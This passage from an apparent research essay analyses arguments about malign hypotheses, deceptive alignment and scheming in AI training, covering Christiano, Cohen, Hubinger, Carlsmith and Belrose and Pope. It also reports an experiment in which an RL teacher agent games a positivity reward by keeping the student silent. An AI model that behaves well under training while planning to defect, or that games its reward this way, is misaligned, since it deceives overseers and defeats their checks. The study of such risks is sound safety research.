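With $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$ and $\delta = 2^{-30}$, the formula gives about 20 + 1,024 queries. In Christiano's case, $\varepsilon$ is almost 1 and $\delta$ is $1/N$, so it again gives about $N$ queries.

The procedure assumes that acting on harmless hypotheses is safe. Kosoy pointed out that it might not be, since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis. Christiano accepted her query count for people who behave deterministically. For people who act partly at random, he expected something like $(\varepsilon/\delta)^2$ queries, or about a million in the numerical example, because a malign hypothesis could then shift probabilities slightly without making a clearly false prediction.

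### How much malign hypotheses outweigh the truth

Christiano thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which would mean about $10^{30}$ queries. He wrote that if models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended model to need 100 bits more than an effective malign one. Cohen's best guess was that the malign model would be longer, since it has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano objected that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

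Cohen also argued that the number of malign hypotheses matters more than their weight. If a single malign hypothesis has $n$ times the weight of the truth, one query is enough to expose it. The number of queries needed grows in proportion to $n$ only if many malign hypotheses err at different times. These hypotheses simulate agents that choose when to err, and he reasoned that many should choose the same moments, because some moments offer much more influence than others. A single query would then eliminate them all. If the agents erred at different times instead, they would use up the designer's willingness to answer queries, but only those that waited would benefit, so none has a reason to go first.

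Christiano replied with a counting argument. Suppose the designer will answer a billion queries and there are two billion competent agents. The learner must then leave some of the two billion best opportunities unguarded at least half the time. Competent agents will do at least as well as they could by using one of those. Hubinger added that the agents might coordinate. Cohen thought this unlikely because the agents can't interact and each would gain by letting the others take the risk.

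If the ratio is as large as Christiano feared, these incentives hardly matter. A program needs about 30 bits to specify any one of the first billion steps. If the shortest malign program is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, there could be a billion malign programs, one for each step, each with about $2^{70}$ times the weight of the correct program. The learner would then have to ask at every step, regardless of what a simulated agent would have preferred. Cohen's answer therefore works only if the ratio is moderate, which depends on what the prior favours.

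### Whether several runs give several hypotheses

Christiano also expected efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. Consulting every serious competitor would multiply the computation needed for each prediction by about $\varepsilon/\delta$. Hubinger made the same point about existing practice, comparing SGD to a local search for a MAP hypothesis, which moves by small improvements and ends at whichever good model is easiest to find. Safety would then depend on that one model being honest, and he doubted that any local search could produce several models sampled independently from the top of the posterior.

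Cohen answered that human-level science requires considering many hypotheses, so a search that considers only one could never produce it. Hubinger replied that SGD doesn't have to do science if it can find a network that does. Such a network might weigh many hypotheses about its input, as in the trained-model reading. But SGD would still have found only one network, and if that network is malign, the alternatives it considers don't constrain it.

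Kosoy suggested running SGD from several random starting points, or adding noise to it as in simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some worse solutions early on and fewer later. The resulting networks could serve as the leading hypotheses. She also proposed training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how quickly the two networks train. Hubinger agreed that this was progress but thought that networks from the same basic training process would be highly correlated, and more so as they got larger.

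The number of runs a developer needs depends on how often training produces an honest network. If one run in three does, ten independent runs will include at least one honest network 98% of the time. If the chance is a small number $p$, reaching 99% takes about $4.6/p$ runs, so the huge ratios that worried Christiano would make this plan impractical too. If SGD always ends at the MAP hypothesis, extra runs don't help, because they all produce the same hypothesis.

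Language models from different developers often make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of test results and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors agreed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

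Errors this strongly correlated do more harm to voting than to a rule that asks an expert when models disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A system that asked an expert whenever the 15 models disagreed would have answered wrongly at most 1.6% of the time, though it might have asked very often.

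That result gives Kosoy's proposal some support, but the 15 models differed in more than their random starting points. Runs of a single training process share their data and architecture, so they may well agree more closely than these models did. Exam questions also don't test for an error that a network deliberately makes only at a particular moment.

### Functions that Bayes finds and SGD does not

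Repeated runs don't help with a function that SGD practically never reaches, such as a pseudorandom function from cryptography. This kind of function uses a secret key to turn each input into an output bit. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key no fast algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random bits.

Suppose the key has 128 bits and a Bayesian learner treats every possible key as a hypothesis. Each labelled example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 150 examples, the chance that any wrong key survives is about one in four million, and the learner predicts every new output correctly. But it has to check about $3 \times 10^{38}$ keys to do this.

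SGD can't learn to predict a pseudorandom function's new outputs better than chance in a reasonable time. If it could, anyone could use it to quickly distinguish the function from a truly random one, on which no learner beats chance, and the function would not be pseudorandom. The mixture bound still holds, because a network of moderate size can compute the function, which is therefore among the hypotheses.

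Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that SGD running for polynomially many steps (a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) can't learn every function computable in polynomial time. This result assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and cryptography depends on them. The same limit applies to every other fast learning algorithm, including any fast approximation to Bayes.

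*Parities* are a more specific problem for gradient descent. In a parity task, the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. With $n$ bits there are $2^n$ possible subsets, and a Bayesian learner needs only slightly more than $n$ examples to find the right one. Ordinary linear algebra can find it quickly. Gradient descent has trouble because any two parities agree on half of all inputs, so a network that computes the parity of a slightly wrong subset does no better than guessing.

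Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, measure this with a quantity they call cross-predictability. If outputs are $+1$ or $-1$, and $F$ and $F'$ are two functions drawn independently from the class,

$$\mathrm{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_X\,F(X)\,F'(X)\right)^2\right]$$

For random parities this is $2^{-n}$. They prove that gradient descent with noise of size $\sigma$ and $m$ examples per step has an error rate of at least

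$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $J$ is the total size of the gradient steps that the network would take on randomly labelled data. With 100 input bits and extremely large batches, $J$ must be more than 300,000 times $\sigma$ before the network can get even 51% of labels right. Every 40 additional bits multiply that figure by about 1,000.

SGD can learn parities in some settings. When each step uses one example, the bound rules nothing out, and Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD can then imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm from a suitable starting point, even with some noise. Abbe and colleagues give conditions in terms of the batch size $b$ and the rounding error $\rho$ in the gradients. If $b\rho < 1/8$, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any algorithm that learns from samples. If $b$ grows faster than $\log n/\rho^2$, SGD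 is no more powerful than an algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the data, and such algorithms can't learn parities efficiently. For $\rho = 1/1024$, the first condition covers batches of fewer than 128 examples and the second concerns batches well above a million.

The suitable starting point is a network built by hand to carry out the algorithm it imitates. Developers instead start from random parameters, for which Abbe and Sandon have a weaker result. They show that noisy gradient descent with large batches fails on a typical parity function. They conjecture that SGD also fails, even without noise, whenever random networks have almost no correlation with the target.

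A network can still learn a parity if the training data provide intermediate steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare the target $x_1x_2x_3$ with $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where each input is $+1$ or $-1$ and most of the inputs are irrelevant. The network has to find three relevant inputs at once for the first target, but for the second it can find them one at a time, using each to find the next. They conjecture that, with $d$ inputs, training time grows as $d^3$ for the first and $d^2$ for the second, a thousandfold difference for 1,000 inputs, and they prove a version of this for certain two-layer networks. An exact Bayesian learner doesn't need these steps, because its posterior doesn't depend on what it learned first.

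### Path dependence

When early learning affects later learning, chance events early in training may change the outcome. In a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger described two extremes. With *high path dependence*, runs of the same training process can produce very different models, and predicting the outcome requires knowing which abilities a network must acquire along the way and how much each one improves its performance. With *low path dependence*, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early on. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both extremes possible, along with anything in between.

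He counted the match that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and the Bayesian posterior as evidence of low path dependence. But training runs that sample perfectly from the posterior end at the same solution only if the posterior also concentrates on functions that behave alike. If it gives two dissimilar functions odds of 2 to 1, for example, the runs will produce two kinds of network.

Researchers study path dependence by changing the *random seed*, a number that sets a network's starting parameters, the order of its training data or both. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Most runs trained similarly, though a few were clear outliers. For models with 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026)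 reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds. In the same paper, adding a preliminary stage of training on artificial data improved the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

Models with similar average scores could still differ in their individual predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured these differences directly, using the KL divergence between models. Models trained with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply. All but the smaller models then slowly converged again, and larger ones did so faster, as Hubinger's argument about correlation would suggest. Models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

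The seeds matter much more on inputs unlike the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found large differences on some standard tests too. On the least stable task, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points across five fine-tuning seeds.

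*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) separates the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. With seven pretraining seeds and 14 fine-tuning seeds for each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. A replication with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds gave 73.6%, which is probably the better estimate. The variation remained across 266 models fine-tuned from points where they had almost the same pretraining loss.

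The same work also paired the starting parameters from each of ten seeds with the data order from every other seed. Starting parameters that had done well with their own data order did no better than others when paired with a new one, and the same was true of data orders. The outcome seems to depend on the combination, although each was run only once. If so, a developer couldn't pick good starting parameters in advance.

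Separate training runs can behave differently where the training data leave the answer open, which is encouraging for Kosoy's proposal. But if most of the variation comes from pretraining, fine-tuning one pretrained model many times will often produce networks that generalise in the same way. A developer would then have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage, to get networks that generalise differently.

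Other researchers have tested whether gradient descent matters by choosing parameters without it. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, drew random parameters until a network classified every training example correctly. On very small datasets, these networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024) qualified this result in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also using small datasets. Extra layers affected random and SGD-trained networks similarly, but wider layers improved generalisation only under SGD. Drawing parameters at random is impractical for larger datasets, so neither result is much evidence about large language models.

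By contrast, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) emphasise the optimiser's role in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They argue that the choice of optimiser affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how quickly it gets there, and that researchers should design optimisers with this in mind. The effects of batch size and learning rate that Mingard and colleagues reported also support this view, though they were minor corrections in the small networks studied.

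### Cold posteriors

Averaging many networks from the posterior should predict better than using one, if the prior and likelihood are right. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They used a method related to Langevin dynamics to draw many parameter settings from an approximate posterior, then averaged the predictions. They also varied a temperature $T$ that changes the weights to

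$$w_T(h \mid D) \propto \left[w(h)\,P(D \mid h)\right]^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. Lowering the temperature towards zero gradually shifts all the weight to the most probable hypothesis, which moves the learner from mixture prediction to MAP prediction. Odds of 2 to 1 between the imitating and honest hypotheses become 1,024 to 1 at $T = 0.1$.

For classifiers of images and film reviews, the posterior average at $T = 1$ predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD, and much lower temperatures gave better results. This finding, called the cold posterior effect, suggests that something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampling, and that ordinary training doesn't succeed by resembling this particular posterior.

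Aitchison (2021), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the cold posterior effect to using the wrong likelihood. Standard image datasets often include only images whose labels several people agree on. If three people agreed, each label provides roughly three times the evidence that the usual likelihood allows for, and a lower temperature partly corrects this. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a sampling method that is far more accurate but needs far more computation. They found little sign of the effect unless they used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

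In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect* (2021), Noci, Roth and colleagues compared explanations for the effect. Artificial curation, data augmentation and a bad prior could each produce it alone, so they thought a single cause unlikely. Under each explanation, the effect is evidence against a particular Bayesian model of the data, and a better model might not need cooling.

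Izmailov and colleagues also found that their accurately sampled mixtures did better than ordinarily trained networks on data like the training data, but surprisingly badly when the data changed. A follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traced this to inputs that never vary in training. For example, the corner pixels of handwritten digits are always black, so the data provide no evidence about the parameters attached to them. Networks drawn from the posterior have random values for those parameters, so noise in the corners disrupts their predictions. MAP prediction does better because the prior pulls those parameters to zero.

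## What the prior favours under each reading

When the data leave a question open, as the black corners of the digit images do, the prior determines how a learner handles new inputs. Arguments about dangerous AI often rely on the claims that the prior favours simple hypotheses and that a dangerous hypothesis is simpler than the safe one. But a hypothesis can be simple in one sense and complicated in another, and the relevant sense depends on the reading.

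### Three meanings of "simple"

On the training reading, a function is simple if a large volume of parameter space computes it. On the trained-model reading, the nearest equivalent to simplicity is how often a kind of source appeared in the training data. On the ideal-learner reading, a hypothesis is usually simple if a short program can express it.

These measures can disagree. Suppose two rules label strings of 100 bits. The parity rule gives a string the label 1 if it contains an odd number of ones. The scoring rule has a weight for each position, adds up the weights for the positions that contain a one, and gives the label 1 if the total passes a threshold. The 100 weights are eight-bit numbers chosen at random.

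A program for the parity rule needs only a short loop, but a program for the scoring rule needs about 800 bits to list the weights. A prior that halves with each extra bit therefore favours parity by a factor of about $10^{240}$. A single-layer network multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The settings in part of its parameter space compute the scoring rule, but no setting computes parity, so parity has a prior of zero for this network.

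A language model given labelled strings in its prompt could favour either rule. If a million training documents used parity and ten used the scoring rule, the model should initially favour parity 100,000 to 1. If the counts were reversed, it should favour the scoring rule by the same odds.

In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns against a further meaning of simplicity, which he calls trivial simplicity. If any of a thousand people in a town could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". If we call the first hypothesis simpler only because it is more probable, then "simpler hypotheses are more probable" is true by definition. The claim has content only if we measure simplicity independently of probability, as Mingard and others did with the length of compressed descriptions.

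There is also a mathematical link between networks and programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each parameter with fixed precision. He asks how small the parameters can be, in total, if the network is to compute a given function. Measured in units of the smallest non-zero parameter, the answer approaches

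$$\frac{K}{\log_2 K}$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the function. A function that needs a million bits of code needs parameters with a total size of about 50,000 units. The network with the best possible combination of fit and small parameters, which weight decay favours, therefore compresses the data about as well as MAP prediction with a prior over programs.

The result applies only to that best network, which training may not find. Musat found no such link for the whole prior. If someone draws the parameters of ever larger networks independently at random, either networks with small parameters become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produces any output. So the most probable network could match the most probable program even though a typical draw from one prior looks nothing like a typical draw from the other.

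### Simulated beings and the universal prior

Christiano's 2016 argument about malign hypotheses is based on program length. The universal prior of Solomonoff induction covers every program, including those that simulate a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. Like the alien civilisation in Shah's example, those beings could predict well at first and later insert a false prediction that serves their interests, for example by leading people to build an AI that works for them. The program can be short because it specifies only the laws and where to read the output, while the simulated beings produce the predictions.

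The beings' program must also match the data so far, so they have to pick out our world from all the possible ones. Christiano thinks their program could compete because an ordinary hypothesis has a similar task. It has to describe the laws of physics and then specify where in the universe the data come from, which may take many bits. Beings who consider only places where a false prediction would be valuable have fewer places to choose from.

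Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a benign program can use the same shortcut by choosing at random among important and exploitable worlds, without simulating anyone. Suppose it takes 200 bits to pick out our data from that distribution over worlds, 60 bits to describe beings who would choose from it, and 40 bits to define it directly. The program that simulates the beings is then 260 bits long, and the direct program is 240 bits long. The beings' program has about $10^{12}$ times the weight of an ordinary 300-bit hypothesis, but the direct program has about a million times the weight of the beings' program.

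These figures are invented, and the disagreement is about whether the program assigned 40 is really shorter than the one assigned 60. Christiano objected in the 2021 thread that a program can be shorter than one of its parts. The shortest definition of an important world might be "whatever world such beings would choose", in which case the direct program has no advantage. Cohen and Hutter answer that intelligence doesn't by itself lead to this behaviour. The beings would also have to ignore the resources the scheme required and how unlikely they were ever to learn whether it had worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings' program really were the simpler explanation, we should believe that similar beings had produced everything we have observed in our lives.

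That last reply will not persuade someone who is willing to accept the conclusion. Nobody can calculate the two lengths, and they also depend on the programming language, so the argument shows that malign programs exist and have positive weight, but not how much. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the argument possibly rather than probably correct for the advanced AI systems that people will build.

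The argument depends on the ideal-learner reading. An ordinary network has a fixed size and a fixed amount of computation for each output, so it can't simulate the history of a civilisation. Nothing in the argument suggests that networks computing anything similar would fill a large volume of parameter space. On the trained-model reading, the hypotheses are sources of the training text, and simulated aliens did not write any of it.

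### Why short or fast programs can still be malign

Demski makes a more general argument in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that doesn't depend on simulated civilisations. A rich class of hypotheses contains malign ones, and some of these score very well, so a powerful search that keeps only high-scoring hypotheses can keep malign ones. The obvious response is to show that malign hypotheses are always more complex than harmless ones, but Demski says researchers know of no way to show this. If they did, Demski says, they could simply use the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

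A malign hypothesis has to contain a goal and a way of planning as well as predict the world, but this may add less length than it seems to. A hypothesis that predicts people already has to describe goals and planning, so it may be able to reuse that description. A hypothesis rich enough to predict text about the whole world may also already contain the information it needs about how developers train and deploy AI systems.

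Demski also suggests that a short piece of extra code might turn any harmless hypothesis into a treacherous one. If the code takes 30 bits, the treacherous version has about a billionth of the original's weight. This low weight would be reassuring if the original were among the hypotheses considered and had only one treacherous version, but there could be a separate version for each moment when an error could occur. A prior can also be nearly ideal for prediction but unsafe to act on, because rare errors barely affect average accuracy.

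A prior could instead favour fast programs, on the theory that planning takes time. Researchers formalise this by looking for the circuit with the fewest logic gates. This circuit need not be a plain table of answers, because a table for 50-bit inputs has about $10^{15}$ entries and an algorithm that needs fewer gates would be preferred. Much of AI consists of finding such algorithms. Hubinger and Kosoy have each proposed cases in which the smallest circuit would be dangerous.

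A third option is to penalise length and time together. In Levin's version, a program's complexity is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time adds as much complexity as one extra bit of length. Demski considers harsher penalties, but points out that a human brain has roughly the same processing power available for each thing a person says or does. A penalty that allows time in proportion to the amount of output would therefore still allow human-like intelligence. A program can also spread a dangerous calculation over its whole run. For example, a trillion steps spread over a million outputs add only a million steps to each.

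Demski's argument also applies to the training reading because its claims are modest. Large networks can probably compute some malign functions, and nobody has proved that these functions occupy a tiny volume of parameter space. The lack of a proof isn't evidence that the volume is large, and Demski doesn't claim the volume is large. The missing proof concerns him because he wants a strong argument that the risk is small before anyone relies on such a system.

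### Deception as a simpler goal

Hubinger goes further in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* and argues that training favours deception by default. He assumes that the training tasks are varied and difficult enough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. The calculation applies when path dependence is low, so that the simplest solution wins. He divides the complexity of a model into three parts:

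$$C = C_{\text{world model}} + C_{\text{planning}} + C_{\text{goal}}$$

Every model that does well needs a good world model and good planning, so Hubinger treats these two terms as equal and compares only the goals. An aligned model might have the designers' whole objective built in, or it might have a pointer, meaning an instruction to find out what the designers want and do that. A deceptive model has some long-term goal of its own and behaves well during training so that it can pursue the goal later. Almost any long-term goal would motivate this, so the model can have the simplest one. A more complicated designers' objective makes the aligned models more complicated, but not the deceptive one.

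An audience member suggested that the deceptive model would be more complex because it must also reason about its training. Hubinger answered that this takes more computation but not more code, since the model works out what the designers want each time it runs, using the world model and planning it already has. The extra reasoning makes it slower, so a preference for fast models would favour honesty. Hubinger doubts that developers will want such a preference. He cites an experiment with translation models in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

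He doesn't know how large the advantage of deception is, but says it matters a great deal whether it is 10 bits or 10,000. If training runs sampled from a posterior with a 10-bit disadvantage for honesty, about one run in a thousand would produce an honest model, whereas a 10,000-bit disadvantage would make repeated runs useless.

Carlsmith suspects that a deceptive model's advantage in simplicity is tiny. A deceptive model also has to understand concepts such as honesty, so the difference depends on the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Suppose the model has $2^{50}$ concepts and gives each one an address of at most 50 bits. With one parameter for each bit, an honest model whose goal has an address of average length needs at most 50 more parameters than the simplest deceptive model, or one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters.

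Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses. If that is right, dividing by the size of the network makes sense, because saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would barely improve a model's performance. But if training samples from a Bayesian posterior, the absolute number of bits determines the odds, and 50 bits correspond to odds of about $10^{15}$ to 1. The same estimate can therefore make the advantage of deception negligible or overwhelming, depending on how training favours simplicity. The larger figure assumes that each extra bit in the address halves the volume of parameter space, which nobody has shown.

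The assumption that the other two terms cancel matters just as much. Carlsmith points out that deceptive reasoning, such as deciding when to stop behaving well, might take additional parameters. In his example, 50 of them would be enough to remove the advantage. He also notes that if training strongly favours simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, provided that is the simplest long-term goal. He is sceptical of this, and in the more familiar stories, deceptive models have goals with some connection to their training.

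### Counting schemers

A related argument is based on the number of models rather than their complexity. Carlsmith calls a model a *schemer* if it behaves well in training as a way of gaining power later. In his strict version of the argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer could have any of a wide range of goals. More schemers than non-schemers therefore get high reward, so other things being equal we should expect SGD to select a schemer. He finds a weaker version more convincing, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

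Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to a case where we know the outcome. Someone trains a network on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right is

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}$$

Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right, so counting them predicts that the network will fail on new problems. In practice, such networks learn to add, although networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else also exist. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers deliberately produced networks with nearly perfect training accuracy that got less than 53% of test examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Many of these networks were close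 in parameter space to the path SGD took to a network that got 98.5% right.

This is a strong objection to giving every *function* equal weight. It doesn't apply to the training reading, which weights each function by its volume and can therefore explain why networks generalise. Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. They point out that its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. But measuring a function's volume doesn't require the principle, because the volume depends on the distribution of starting parameters, which developers choose.

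Hubinger accepted that counting functions is invalid and said that his own arguments were about parameter settings or programs. Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner object that priors over programs are irrelevant too, because deep learning adjusts the parameters of a calculation whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so.

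Bushnaq's example of unused bits supports Hubinger's reply, because it produces a preference for simplicity among programs of equal length. But a difference of 50 bits between programs would carry over to networks only if something like Bushnaq's doubtful second conjecture held for their architecture. Turner argued that the useful question is what volume of parameter space leads to scheming. According to Turner, Hubinger agreed that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to answer it.

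Belrose and Pope think that what researchers know about networks makes scheming unlikely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody is testing it. But this tendency can't be very strong in language models, since they also have to give a completely different answer when someone adds the word "not" to a question.

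Their objection to a separate "goal slot" weakens Hubinger's calculation more. They argue that a network usually performs better when training shapes all of it for its tasks than when it is built from reusable parts. They also see a goal as a way of describing a system's behaviour rather than something stored inside it. If they are right, $C_{\text{goal}}$ isn't a separate term, and we can't assume that everything else cancels.

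Hubinger's calculation is easiest to defend on the ideal-learner reading, where a designer can stipulate a prior over program lengths. But that designer can also have the learner predict with many hypotheses and ask for help when their predictions differ. Hubinger's conclusion is about the single network that training produces, so he needs the training reading, together with evidence that parameter volume tracks program length closely enough. On the trained-model reading, the prior depends on how often deceptive authors appear in the training data. If they wrote one document in a thousand, a well-trained model should initially assign them a weight of about 0.001, however simple their goals were.

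### A penalty for departing from an imitator

A penalty for KL divergence from a base model can fail to restrain a reward-seeking agent. The disastrous plan, for example, incurred a total penalty of at most 20 bits. In their 2025 conference paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell analyse this problem for base models that are Bayesian imitators of people.

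Suppose, for example, that the demonstrator never presses a certain button, but the imitator is uncertain about this and assigns a 5% probability to pressing it. An agent that presses the button 5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, so it receives no penalty, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. Training an imitator keeps the divergence small in a different direction, from the demonstrator to the imitator, where it is only about 0.07 bits here.

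The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. Let $\xi$ be an imitator that uses Solomonoff's mixture of programs, let $U$ be the agent's utility function, such as its total reward, and let $E$ be an event that happens for the first time after history $h$. Choose any target value $v$ below the most that the agent could expect to achieve. There is then a policy $\pi$ that achieves more than $v$ and satisfies

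$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < \frac{d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h))}{\log 2}$$

Each $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the item in brackets, and $d$ is a small constant. The divergence covers everything the agent does from the event to the end of the period.

The proof modifies any program in the imitator's mixture so that it behaves as before until $E$ happens and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The modification needs code that recognises $E$ and searches for a policy that achieves more than $v$. If this takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the modified program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until $E$, so training data from before then cannot change this ratio. The imitator must therefore still give the modified program, which predicts that the demonstrator will switch to $\pi$, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight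 of the original. The switch adds roughly $\Delta$ bits to the program once, and continuing to follow $\pi$ adds almost none.

These modified programs are like the imitating hypothesis, with $E$ in place of the date. The term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ appears because the search takes $v\,\xi(h)$ as an input. The term needn't be large, since we can adjust $v$ slightly until the product is easy to describe.

Suppose $\Delta$ is 300. Only sampling actions from the imitator would produce the switch about once in $10^{90}$ attempts. But an agent allowed 0.01 bits per action can use 1,000 bits over 100,000 actions, which is more than enough. More training data would help very little. It affects the bound only by reducing the number of simple events that have yet to happen, and the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

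The theorem implies that $\pi$ is harmful only if we also assume that the reward is flawed in a way that makes nearly maximal reward dangerous, for example because the agent could get it permanently only by taking control of its own reward.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and his co-authors trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model, a 2023 language model called Mixtral-8x7B, also wrote the student's replies. After each student reply, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate model judged the reply to be. A conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent had a strict limit of either 10 or 20 nats on its total divergence over the conversation, instead of a fixed penalty per token, which they had found difficult to tune. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat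 limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence leaves room for more replies. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish a pattern in which both sides stayed silent. Continuing the pattern then took few nats. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not always keep the student silent, but it still used almost all of them trying. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the limit, empty replies became more frequent with 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10.

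GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations and chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7%. A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that even this rate is probably too high, since a real teacher would hardly ever keep ignoring a student who had said "I didn't want to bother you."

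The experiment supports only part of the argument. In the theorem, the agent's behaviour is simple because a short program can search for whatever earns the most reward, but silence is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and his co-authors acknowledge. They also say that the base model and the reinforcement learning were too weak to test the theorem directly.

### Whether a language model meets the premise

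Mixtral's developers trained it to minimise log loss rather than building it as an explicit Bayesian imitator. The best predictor under log loss is a Bayesian mixture over the sources in the training data, but the theorem requires a mixture over all programs, including ones that describe no source in the data. If no author in the training data ever switches behaviour after some event $E$, a mixture over those authors can give the switch zero probability, which would make the penalty infinite.

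The theorem also concerns situations that never occur in training, where log loss doesn't constrain the network. A real network might give a strange but simple policy more probability than Solomonoff's mixture does, or much less. In particular, there is no reason to expect the penalty for a switch to stay almost constant as the training data grow.

The silent teacher can be explained without program length. Text from the internet includes blank forms, broken transcripts and lines that repeat for pages, so after several empty turns it is reasonable to predict another. The prior may therefore favour silence because such patterns are common in the training data. This would be evidence for the trained-model reading, with frequency as the prior.

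The practical warning still applies under this reading, because it doesn't depend on why the base model gives a behaviour some probability. If the total probability of a bad policy under the base model is $p$, the agent can adopt that policy with a total penalty of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A developer who looks only at the average penalty per token could miss this, because a single large penalty hardly changes the average in a long conversation.

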